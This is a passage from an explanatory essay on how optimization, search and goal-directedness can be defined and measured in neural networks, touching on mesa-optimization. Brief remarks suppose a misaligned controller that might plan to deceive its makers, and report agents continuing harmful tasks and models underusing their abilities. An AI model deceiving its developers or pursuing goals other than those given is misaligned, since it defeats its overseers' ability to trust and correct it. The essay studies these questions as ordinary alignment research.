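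"Measuring Goal-Directedness" adds that MEG describes behavior only in the situations where it was measured. If huskies and snow always appear together in the test pictures, a classifier that has learned to treat snow as a sign of a husky can get a perfect MEG score for the goal "be correct" and the same score for the goal "say husky when there is snow".

### Tests on language models

Someone who fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying, and MEG gives a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

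GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. If random building gives towers that average 15 centimeters, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model's towers average 17, then GD is 2/3. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

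The tasks used three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could take any number of inaccurate measurements of each block. To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build towers despite random actions and irrelevant text.

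The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and the shortfall was clearest when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still did not make full use of its abilities.

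The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. All eight are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The test also covers only the goal given in the prompt, and a model that stops measuring early may be following a habit from training, such as keeping its answers short. The ratio makes sense only for systems that can perform below their own ability. An image classifier can't, so it would score 1 whatever its accuracy.

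*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on mazes drawn in text. The model saw the whole maze and moved one square at a time toward a goal. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model did not rely on a particular layout.

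When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward it. In another maze, where the key was on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained also collected keys it couldn't use, but Arghal and colleagues' model had explicit instructions about the goal. Assuming that the model is trying to reach the goal predicts most of its moves, and assuming that it is also drawn to keys helps predict the rest.

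A wrong move can also come from a wrong belief, so Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. They took this as a sign that many failures came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This evidence is fairly weak. In open space, two of the four directions usually bring the model closer to the goal, so even an inaccurate map would make many wrong moves look right by chance. Over all moves, the reconstructed maze predicted the model's behavior less well than the real maze did (82.5% against about 87%). The model's moves also did not change after interventions at a single layer, at the positions where the probe read the activations.

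### Dependence on the observer

Some researchers doubt that any such test can settle whether a system has a goal, because the answer depends on the observer. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) interpret the intentional stance to mean that we can ask only how well the description "goal-directed agent" fits a system, and that there is no observer-independent fact about whether the system is one.

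*Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of computer-using AI agents that continue with harmful or senseless tasks, illustrates the observer's influence. The study used a language model to judge the agents' behavior and told it that flagging too many cases of "blind goal-directedness" was better than flagging too few. That makes sense if the aim is to catch everything dangerous, but a judge with stricter instructions would probably find fewer cases in the same records.

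Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any test of agency requires an observer to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its output count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Similarly, one observer could call a classifier adaptive because it responds to each picture, while another could call it a fixed function.

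Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. This is a weak objection to MEG, which gives every such mouse a score of zero. A more serious objection is that the same behavior can fit goals of differing precision. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also point out that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another, as when one mouse moves away from the cheese and a second has to work out whether the first is bluffing.

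A measurement that depends on choices can still be useful. Observers who agree on the options, the target and the rival explanations will all get the same number from Orseau and colleagues' formula, and likewise from MacDermott and colleagues'. Orseau and colleagues call theirs a subjective probability. For safety, the greater difficulty is that someone has to think of the right target first. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score can be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure.

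Filan had another objection to defining optimizers by how we predict them. Anyone with a program's source code can calculate what it will do without ascribing a goal to it, so under this definition no program would count as an optimizer to someone who understood it well enough. Yet gradient ascent, which climbs a function step by step, still seems like optimization to someone who understands it completely. Filan counts it as optimization because each step improves the objective a little, which one can see from the algorithm without running it.

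## Searching among candidates or computing the answer directly

Filan recognized gradient ascent as optimization by looking at its steps. Doing the same for a trained network requires knowing which steps to look for. These are usually taken to be the steps of search, which every optimizer must perform under the 2019 definition. According to *Searching for Search*, typical search algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine the space of solutions. For example, a program looking for √2 might try 1.5, find that its square, 2.25, is too large, and try a smaller number next. If it ignored the results when making new guesses, it could only keep the best of the numbers it happened to try.

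### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that people use "optimization" for two different things. Yudkowsky had measured optimization by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities, and Demski asked what kind of space this is.

Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, evaluates it, and tries again. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck early. It can construct any candidate in the search space, trying one candidate doesn't change how good another will be, and only the final output matters.

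The main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it flies only one path, so it can't try several and keep the best. A bad turn limits what it can do next. The other paths are hypothetical, so anyone measuring the missile's optimization power has to decide what could have happened instead. They may also have to infer the objective, because a controller need not contain one explicitly.

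A thermostat is a simple controller. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, a 2021 essay on a similar distinction, points out that many feedback controllers work well even when our model of the system isn't quite correct. A chess program with a built-in tree search is a controller over a whole game, since every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection.

The 2019 definition covers only selection, and Demski doubted this was the right choice. The definition excludes plants, for example, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent explicit target. A powerful controller might also be severely misaligned, although it would probably not plan to deceive its makers without a search.

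In August 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained networks, calling those that search mesa-searchers and those that only steer mesa-controllers. He was responding to experiments in which agents kept getting better at a task after training had fixed their weights. For example, an agent given several slot machines that pay out at different rates tries them all and then stays with the best. Demski thought mesa-controllers sounded less worrying than mesa-searchers because they don't plan with a model of the world. But a network that learns while it runs can adapt to new situations and come up with novel behavior, and the experiments didn't show whether the agents searched.

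One commenter found the results unsurprising, since any good policy bases its actions on what it has observed, just as a program that plays Pong has to respond to the ball's position. The commenter saw practically no evidence of search in the results. Demski's example suggests that the difference between responding to observations and learning is one of degree. Suppose rainy spells vary in length, and rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. A network that has picked this up will predict more rain after one rainy day, which looks a little like learning. The more kinds of weather pattern it can pick up, the more it resembles a general learning algorithm.

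### Where the classifier fits

An ordinary image classifier scores all its labels in one pass instead of trying them one after another. Its last layer could at most be read as a very small selection process, since it holds a row of weights for each class and measures how well the picture's features match each row. Demski counts even a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others, as a basic form of selection, but one with a limited ability to optimize because it runs only once. A classifier with 1,000 classes likewise makes its 1,000 comparisons once, and no result affects any other comparison.

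The classifier doesn't fit the description of a controller much better. Demski notes that a search turns into pure control as the resources needed to evaluate an option approach infinity, since the process then has to output one option and try to make it a good one. A classifier is in that position because it can't check its label. But a controller normally gets some feedback along the way, while a classifier gets none unless someone connects its label to something that changes what it sees next, such as the camera that follows a person.

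One could also imagine the later layers steering the activations as a missile steers itself, and the error correction in language models looks a little like this. Still, these layers receive no outside information about whether the label is right. The classifier is therefore neither a selector nor a controller in any full sense, and the same goes for two of the other test systems:

| System | Tries and scores candidates | Steers by feedback |
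|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | At most once, in the last layer | No |
| Lookup table | No | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Square-root program | Yes, one guess at a time | Only within its own calculation |
| Chess network | Unknown without looking inside | Yes, over a whole game |

Demski was not satisfied with any exact version of the distinction between selection and control. In one version, only the final result matters for selection, while every result along the way matters for control. Evolution by natural selection is a counterexample because it seems to be selection but has no final result. Demski also considered that selection and control might be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. If so, we can ask what happens inside any network and how well its one output does in the world, but only the first question bears on whether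 the network searches.

### Functions and algorithms

A function in the mathematical sense is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for computing the output from the input, and many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one program might search for each answer while another looks up the same answers in a table.

A neural network can approximate a search algorithm's outputs without searching. One writer had argued that some networks must run search algorithms because neural networks can approximate any function, but withdrew the argument after a critic pointed this out. The critic also suggested that a feedforward network with fixed weights is not importantly different from a lookup table. That overstates the similarity, because a classifier with a few million weights can't store a separate answer for every possible picture and has to compute the label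 from features that many pictures share.

A program that searches for answers can be built as a much smaller circuit than a table that stores them all. In the discussion of Demski's 2020 essay, one researcher pointed out that a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple components, can run a program without needing many more components than the program has steps. A search that takes a million steps therefore needs a circuit of perhaps tens of millions of components, while a complete table for 100-bit inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Demski concluded that the smallest circuit for a task would run the search unless the search time grew exponentially or faster with the size of the input. Training won't necessarily find that smallest circuit.

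A recent design falls between a searcher and a lookup table. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes a network with an external memory that carries out A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a graph. A\* repeatedly extends the route with the smallest sum of length so far and estimated length remaining. The network builds a tree of routes in its memory, as the ordinary algorithm does. But its designers computed the weights from a list of all the valid steps for one particular graph, so the network encodes a search of that graph rather than a general A\* solver.

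This network carries out the steps of a search, but its designers fixed the result in advance. If someone changed the cost of one road, the network might not find the new cheapest route. It seems to meet the criterion because it generates and evaluates candidates, but a recording of a search would meet it almost as well. A stricter criterion would require the network's choice to depend on the evaluations, so that it would choose another candidate if that one scored better.

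### Direct and amortized optimization

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a pair of terms for the two ways of getting a good answer. A direct optimizer looks for the best answer to each new problem x when the problem arrives. If S(x, y) is the score of answer y, it computes

y\*(x) = the y that maximizes S(x, y).

Amortized optimization starts from a collection of problems with known good answers and trains a function f to reproduce them. It chooses the weights φ that minimize the average error

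E[ L(y\*, f(x; φ)) ],

where L measures how far the function's answer is from the good one. For a new problem, it only has to compute f(x; φ) once. The name comes from spreading a large cost over many uses. If a search costs as much as 1,000 forward passes and training costs as much as 10 million, training pays for itself after about 10,000 problems.

One reader gave the example of a separate model that scores a language model's answers. A program can generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. Alternatively, developers can use the scores to train the language model until its first answer is usually good. Both methods use the same objective, but only the first computes scores when a user asks a question.

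Millidge counts nearly all supervised learning as amortized, including image classifiers. The term fits image classifiers a little loosely, because people can usually label the training images at a glance, so the network doesn't replace a long search. The term better fits a chess network trained to imitate moves chosen by a tree search.

According to Millidge, the two kinds of optimizer also carry different risks. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave very differently from how it did before, while an amortized one depends on how well its training generalizes and tends to stay close to past behavior. Commenters objected that this doesn't make amortized systems inherently safer, since almost anything can be described as fitting a distribution. Amortized training might also produce a network that performs direct optimization internally, which is the original worry about mesa-optimization.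 Millidge accepts this possibility. One reader remarked that "direct optimizer" means almost the same as "optimizer" in the 2019 definition. That is largely true, and "amortized optimizer" is the more useful term because it names the alternative.

*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's summary and recommendation of Beren's post, treats searching among candidates and computing the answer directly as ends of a spectrum. Many systems lie in between. AlphaGo, for example, uses trained networks to suggest promising moves and then searches among them.

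*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, gives a reason to expect trained networks to lie near the amortized end. Search makes a program shorter, but it uses computation and memory. A network has a fixed amount of both, and could use them for a better direct mapping instead. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcut to learn.

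*Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) describes a solver for constraint problems such as Sudoku. It combines a network that works out what follows from the clues with a learned guide for a conventional search. The guide did not improve accuracy because the network already produced the whole solution directly, which made search unnecessary. A search built into a system may therefore contribute nothing to its answers.

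### Two classifiers for the same digits

An image classifier can also be a direct optimizer. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built one for handwritten digits in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They wanted it to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker makes to a picture so that a network mislabels it.

They trained ten generative models, one for each digit. Each contains a network G that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of its digit. To classify a picture x, the program looks for the z that makes each model's picture as similar to x as possible. Leaving out a constant, the score for digit y is

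ℓ(y) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² ÷ (2σ²) − penalty(z) ].

The first term is the squared difference between the two pictures, added up over all pixels, and σ sets how heavily a mismatch counts. The penalty discourages values of z that are unlikely under the model. For each digit, the program evaluates 8,000 random values of z, takes the best and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Across the ten digits, this takes 80,000 random candidates and 500 gradient steps per picture. The program then chooses the digit with the best score.

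The design also includes an amortized alternative, a second network for each generative model that estimates a good z from the picture in a single pass. Schott and colleagues used these networks only during training. At test time they used the search instead, because an attacker could fool these networks like any other neural network.

The program was about as accurate as a feedforward network on ordinary test digits, but it responded very differently to attacks. The table gives the percentage of digits each classifier still labelled correctly when the researchers combined all their attacks. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the overall size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

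| Classifier | No attack | Overall size up to 1.5 | Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels, by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Feedforward, trained on attacked digits | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbor | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Generative | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |

The generative classifier did best against two kinds of attack and badly against the third, though a version that first turned every pixel black or white reached 77% accuracy against the third. The changes that fooled the generative classifier usually made the digit look ambiguous to people too. When Schott and colleagues altered random noise to make the classifiers as confident as possible, the feedforward networks became highly confident that unrecognizable pictures were digits, but the generative classifier did not.

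The first and last rows show why the algorithm matters as well as the answers. The two classifiers compute nearly the same function on ordinary digits, and someone who tested them only on those would have little reason to think that one of them searches. Their answers differ on unusual pictures. But search doesn't fully explain the searching classifier's resistance to attacks, because the nearest-neighbor classifier, which just compares the picture with stored examples and returns the label of the closest, also resisted most of them far better than the ordinary feedforward network. Schott and colleagues also acknowledged that their design hides the gradients many attacks rely on, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

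A commenter on the 2019 paper described a "mesa-optimizing" image classifier, evidently the one in this study, as better and more human-like than ordinary ones, and expected such designs to become dominant. Another commenter objected that a mesa-optimizer would run once on each input, whereas this program runs ten optimizations. The second commenter also said that each of the ten optimizes the fit of its own digit, which differs from the base objective of finding the right label.

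The objection about the number of runs is weak, since a planner may run many small searches before it acts. The objection about the objective is right for each of the ten parts, but less clearly right for the whole program, which compares ten labels and picks the one that fits best. A better reason not to call this mesa-optimization is that training produced only the generative models, while the researchers wrote the loop that tries values of z and the score that ranks them. The program shows that a classifier can search, but not whether training would ever produce such a search on its own.

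The method did not carry over easily to harder pictures. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the program reached only 54% accuracy. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) called the digit classifier an existence proof that generative models can be very robust, but warned that success on these digits often doesn't transfer to other data.

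Better generative models have since made the approach practical. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures of a given class. Their program adds noise to a picture, has the network predict the noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. They compared this method with ordinary classifiers on five collections of pictures or text in which misleading cues, such as the background, usually go with the right label. The generative classifiers did best on all five when the cues failed. On the hardest group of bird photographs in the Waterbirds collection, they were 79.4% accurate, compared with 32.2% for a standard classifier. On ordinary test examples, they did best on three of the five collections but clearly worse on one, a set of online comments (79.8% against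 90.6%).

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to training. An ordinary classifier can get a low loss from the background alone, but a generative model has to learn the whole picture. So the results are not evidence that search makes a classifier better. The digit classifier that Schott and colleagues built is also a much clearer case of search, because it uses the scores of early candidates to find better ones. This program tries every label once and keeps the best, and no score affects which label it tries next. That is close to what the last layer of an ordinary classifier does, since it also scores every class once.

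### Solving without candidates

Search is not the only way to find the best answer. Take the equations 2x + y = 7 and x + 3y = 11. Gauss–Jordan elimination doubles the second equation and subtracts the first, which leaves 5y = 15. Therefore y is 3 and x is 2. A gradient descent program could find the same numbers by minimizing

(2x + y − 7)² + (x + 3y − 11)²,

starting from a guess and improving it. Both methods end at the minimum, but elimination never tries a value and never measures an error.

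*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. In a discussion with John Wentworth, its author gave elimination as an example of optimization without search. Wentworth used the word more broadly, for any general process that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a solution, and he considered trying out candidates just one inefficient way to do that. The author replied that it seemed strange to call elimination a search algorithm, and another participant complained that even lookup tables would qualify. Wentworth answered that his definition excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems.

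Neither usage includes quite the right networks. If search requires candidates, the definition excludes a network that could compute the best plan directly, although its plan would be just as good. The essay makes a similar point by describing an infinitely efficient search as optimal control, which never considers a bad action. Wentworth's usage includes such a network if it can handle many problems, but may exclude one that looks ahead in chess and can do nothing else.

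An ordinary image classifier falls outside both. It generates candidates only in the weakest sense, and it handles one kind of problem. Elimination works from equations that define what a solution must satisfy, but a classifier's input, such as a picture of a dog, doesn't define what would make a label correct.

Human problem solving makes the criterion even harder to apply. NicholasKees and janus point out in *Searching for Search* that people often look for constraints and rarely list solutions and score them. Someone planning a long trip knows that they will need to book a flight and get to the airport, almost wherever they are going. A chess player may look for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them. If a network searched over threats in this way, a researcher who examined it for candidate moves could miss the search entirely.

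NicholasKees and janus therefore suggest a more general description, in which a search narrows a large space of candidates to one solution that meets some criterion. This covers human reasoning, but it also counts the image classifier as search again, which was the problem their essay began with.

### Whether search is clear enough to look for

Rubi Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to define search so that researchers would know what to look for in a network. Hudson started from three methods. In "babble and prune", a program generates random options and uses the best to guide the next round. Gradient descent keeps a single option and modifies it. Binary search starts with all the options and discards half of them at each step, without scoring any of them.

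These methods have little in common. Hudson listed ten kinds of step that a search might contain, including generating, eliminating, comparing, merging and splitting options, and noted that some can stand in for others. For instance, merging two options can amount to modifying one and eliminating the other. A search may also run over actions, outcomes or points in between. The definition that covers all these cases, which Hudson called "useless," describes a process that generates sets of options, uses them to produce new sets, and ends by choosing one action.

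A thermostat could count as searching over the two options "up" and "down". A network may only approximate search, using a series of heuristics that match no algorithm a person would write. Hudson also doubted that most forms of search would involve a consistent objective. Without one, finding the search would not reveal what the network is optimizing for. Hudson concluded that looking for search might not be worth the effort, and that anyone who tries should look for individual steps, such as evaluating or modifying an option.

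One reader replied that some versions of the question are easy enough to check. If a chess network generates candidate continuations and prunes the bad ones, probes should find possible future positions in its activations, and the bad continuations should be easier to find in early layers than in late ones. This seems a good answer to Hudson's doubts, because researchers can test for one kind of search without a definition that covers every kind, although a negative result would rule out only the kind they tested.

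Hudson agreed with another reader that language models can search in their written output if someone asks them to list ten options, rate them and pick the best. But Hudson rejected the reader's other example, that language models obviously search already because they evaluate every possible next token and choose the most probable. A forward pass outputs the whole distribution over tokens, so a search inside the network would have to compare several distributions, and a network can produce a single distribution without any search. The same reply applies to an image classifier, whose 1,000 probabilities together form one answer.

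## Whether an objective is represented and can be changed

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that runs a search and also explicitly represents the objective it searches with, so finding a search inside a network is not enough. People have since read "explicitly represented" in three ways. It can mean that a researcher can decode the objective from the network's internals, that the network uses the objective to produce its output, or that if someone replaced the objective, the rest of the network would optimize for the new one.

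### Decoding, using and replacing

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett took an "explicit" objective to mean one whose content is easy to extract. A commenter asked whether an objective stored in a neural network's connections would count. Barnett wouldn't call it explicit, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. On this reading, whether an objective is explicit depends on the researcher's tools, so a better probe could make it explicit without any change to the network.

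A network may also ignore what a researcher can decode, as the CoinRun agent ignored its critic's scores when it chose its actions.

Conversely, a process can follow an objective that it never computes. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that evolution does not fit the 2019 definition, partly because nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness. A commenter asked why that should matter and imagined hardware that makes the same weight updates as gradient descent without calculating the loss. The essay's author guessed that such hardware would be wildly inefficient.

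In fact, ordinary classifier training is already close to this. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class j is

pⱼ − tⱼ,

where tⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the scores 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the slopes are about −0.06, 0.05 and 0.02. A programmer could delete the line that computes the loss itself, and training would still produce the same weights.

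The commenter's own example was a line of code that repeats the step

y → y(1.5 − xy²/2).

This is Newton's method for improving y as an estimate of 1/√x. It reduces the error |x − 1/y²|, but that expression appears nowhere in the code. The square-root program can also be written so that its objective doesn't appear. Its Newton step, (x + 2/x)/2, equals x − (x² − 2)/(2x), but only the second form contains the error x² − 2.

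The commenter therefore suggested requiring only that one can work out the objective fairly directly from the mechanism, without simulating the whole process to see where it ends up. This is better than requiring the formula to appear literally, and it still rules out objectives that an observer makes up afterwards.

Checkmate in a chess system is an example of an objective that someone could replace. The system contains checkmate as a set of conditions on the board, so a programmer can find it and change it by editing certain bits.

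### Every computation minimizes something

Looking for an objective is harder than it sounds, because every computation has one. For any function g and input x,

g(x) = the y that minimizes |y − g(x)|².

The odd-or-even program minimizes the distance between its answer and the right answer. So does a classifier, if "right" means whatever the classifier outputs. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020) points out that anything maximizes an objective that rewards whatever actually happens, as the brick's does. It adds that such an objective is not "optimizable" in any useful sense, and sets aside objectives that one can define only from the results of optimizing them.

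This suggests accepting an objective only if we can evaluate it without already having the answer. The square-root program's objective passes because we can square a guess and compare the result with 2 without knowing √2. The formula above fails because it contains g(x).

Unfortunately, a cleverer formula gets around this condition. Let a₀ be the picture and let a₁, …, a_L be any proposed activations for the layers of a classifier. Their total error is

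E = |a₁ − f(W₁a₀ + b₁)|² + … + |a_L − f(W_L a_{L−1} + b_L)|².

E is zero only if every layer's activations follow correctly from the previous layer's, so the forward pass finds E's unique minimum. Yet we can evaluate E for made-up activations without knowing the true ones. The same construction works for any program whose steps can be checked individually.

A stricter condition would require that checking an answer take less work than finding it. This would exclude E, which takes about as much work to evaluate as a forward pass. It would still admit a pocket calculator that divides 56 by 8, since the calculator finds the y that minimizes (8y − 56)² and multiplying is easier than dividing. It would also admit a table of solved Sudoku puzzles, because a filled grid is much easier to check than to find. The condition concerns only the problem. To learn how a system solves it, one has to ask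 whether the system itself evaluates the objective, or its slope, along the way, and whether the result changes what it does next.

### What softmax maximizes

The last step of a classifier provides a less artificial example. For scores s₁, …, sₙ and a positive number T, called the temperature, consider all probability distributions p and the quantity

F(p) = (p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ) − T(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

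The first part is the expected score, and the second is T times the entropy. Softmax gives exactly the distribution that maximizes F. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives this by adding a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the slope for each pᵢ to zero:

sᵢ − T(1 + log pᵢ) − λ = 0.

So pᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), which is softmax. The maximum is unique because F is strictly concave, meaning it curves downward in every direction.

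An ordinary classifier uses T = 1. For the scores 5, 2 and 1, putting all the probability on the first class gives F = 5, and spreading it evenly gives about 3.77. The softmax distribution gives 5.07. In general, according to *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), the maximum is

T log(exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T)),

which is never below the highest score and never more than T log n above it.

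So every classifier that ends in softmax solves an optimization problem exactly for each picture. The objective F passes the previous section's test, because one can evaluate it for any distribution without computing softmax. But when T = 1, F(p) equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the softmax distribution. Maximizing F is therefore the same as minimizing the distance to the answer, the trivial objective that the test was supposed to exclude.

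The network takes exponentials and divides by their sum, without evaluating F for any distribution either. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) describes the same outputs, just as exactly, as the probability that each class would score highest if a certain kind of random noise were added to every score. This is weak evidence that a classifier actually adds noise and compares the results, and the fact that softmax maximizes F is equally weak evidence of an internal objective. F is also higher when probability goes to high-scoring classes and when it is spread out, whatever the scores mean. If snow has wrongly raised the score for "husky", softmax will give "husky" too high a probability.

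### Layers built as steps of a solver

Designers can also make a whole network carry out an optimization procedure. Suppose that each column of a table A describes a visual feature, and that the task is to find amounts y, none of them negative, for which the mixture Ay reproduces a picture x as closely as possible. One step of gradient descent on ½|Ay − x|², with negative amounts then set to zero, is

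y → ReLU((I − ηAᵀA)y + ηAᵀx),

where η is the step size, Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the table that leaves y unchanged. This is a layer of the usual form f(Wy + b), except that the bias depends on the picture. Stacking ten such layers gives a feedforward network that takes ten steps of the procedure. Engineers call this unrolling, and they often let training adjust the weights afterwards.

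CRATE, a 2023 transformer design used for image classification, applies this idea to a larger model. Its designers derived each block from two approximate optimization steps. One compresses the representation of the image, and the other makes it sparse, so that most of its numbers are zero. A classifier can therefore have layers that optimize by design. But their objective is a compressed, sparse representation, and only the training loss depends on the correct label.

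A solver step can be written as an ordinary layer, f(Wy + b), with W = I − ηAᵀA. Only special weights satisfy this condition, so having the form f(Wy + b) doesn't show that a layer is optimizing anything.

Energy-based models keep the objective separate from the search for an answer. Such a model learns a function, the energy, that is low for good answers and high for bad ones, and then searches for an answer with low energy. In an example from *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), designers train an energy on a single constraint, such as the rule that a row of a chessboard must hold exactly one queen. The IRED method learns a series of energies, uses them in order from smoothest to sharpest, and takes more steps on harder problems. It solves harder Sudoku puzzles and plans paths through larger graphs than those in its training set.

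*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) brings this approach to language and vision models. The network assigns an energy to each pair of input and candidate prediction. At run time, a program can take more steps to improve each candidate, or start from several candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy.

These models meet all three readings of "explicitly represented". Anyone can read the energy, the program uses it to choose an answer, and a designer can add a term to it and get answers that also satisfy the new requirement. They are not evidence that training produces such a structure on its own, because people wrote the loop that lowers the energy, as Schott and colleagues did for their digit classifier.

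### A Q-network and a classifier

A deep Q-network is a harder case. It takes in a situation, such as the screen of a video game, and outputs one number for each action. Each number is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The program then takes the action with the highest number.

One of the 2019 authors thought that this might be rudimentary optimization, since the program picks the maximum of a function that "literally" represents the agent's objective. The author contrasted it with agents that are rewarded in training for acting well but are not required to score anything, and was quite confused about the case. Tom Everitt had counted such networks, along with trees, among the systems that behave as if they optimize but do not search.

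Q-networks and classifiers work in the same way, which is a good reason to treat them alike. Both compute a list of numbers in one forward pass and pick the largest. They can even be the same network. Suppose the player in a one-step game sees a picture and gets 1 point for choosing the correct label. The expected reward for a label is then the probability that it is correct, so a perfect Q-network for this game outputs the same probabilities as a perfect classifier. If the Q-network optimizes by taking the maximum, so does the classifier.

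A classifier's probabilities and a Q-network's values mean different things, which is a reason to treat them differently. The probabilities describe the picture but don't determine what to do about it. Suppose a classifier gives a mole a 0.9 probability of being harmless and a 0.1 probability of being cancerous. If the penalty is 100 for missing a cancer and 5 for a biopsy, sending the patient home has an expected penalty of 10, so the biopsy is better even though "harmless" is the more probable label. A Q-network trained on these penalties would favor the biopsy directly. With the classifier, the objective is in a separate table of penalties, which the hospital can change without retraining anything.

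A Q-network has no such table. Its training has mixed the reward with everything else that affects the estimates, and even choosing the action with the lowest estimate instead of the highest doesn't reverse its goal. Suppose going left loses 1 point and ends the game, while going right leads to a room where the player can either gain 10 points or lose 100. The Q-network scores left at −1 and right at 10, because each score estimates the total from playing well after that move. A program that picks the lowest score therefore goes left and loses 1 point, although the lowest possible total comes from going right and losing 100.

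A Q-network's estimates are easy to decode and, unlike the CoinRun critic's, they determine its actions. But the objective behind them is hard to replace. Barnett pointed out that the only selection in a simple feedforward agent is the maximum taken over the last layer. As with the classifier, it would be odd to call the whole network an optimizer because of that one step, even when the numbers being compared are estimates of value.

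### How much a small change should change

In hand-written search programs, the target is an identifiable part of the program. *Searching for Search* points out that it is an evaluation function in Monte Carlo tree search and a location in A\*, which estimates the remaining distance to it. Changing either one changes how the program narrows its options. The essay argues that a general-purpose search would probably take its target as an input, because a target built into the procedure would limit it to one problem. Even a system with a single final goal could benefit from taking targets as inputs if it breaks problems into parts, because each part has its own target.

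Ease of redirection was also one of Flint's scales for comparing optimizing systems, but ease alone is too weak a test for an objective. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights and one bias for each class. If those for "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the network will call cats dogs and dogs cats as reliably as it named them correctly before. Every earlier layer still computes exactly what it did, so the swap has only changed the names of the answers, and no part of the network has begun to work toward anything new.

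A better test asks what else changes:

| System | Small change | Effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Exchange two classes in the last layer | None |
| Lookup table | Exchange two labels as it prints them | None |
| Deep Q-network | Take the lowest number | None within the forward pass |
| Thermostat | Turn the dial | The heating runs at different times |
| Square-root program | Replace 2 with 3 | Every later estimate moves toward √3 |
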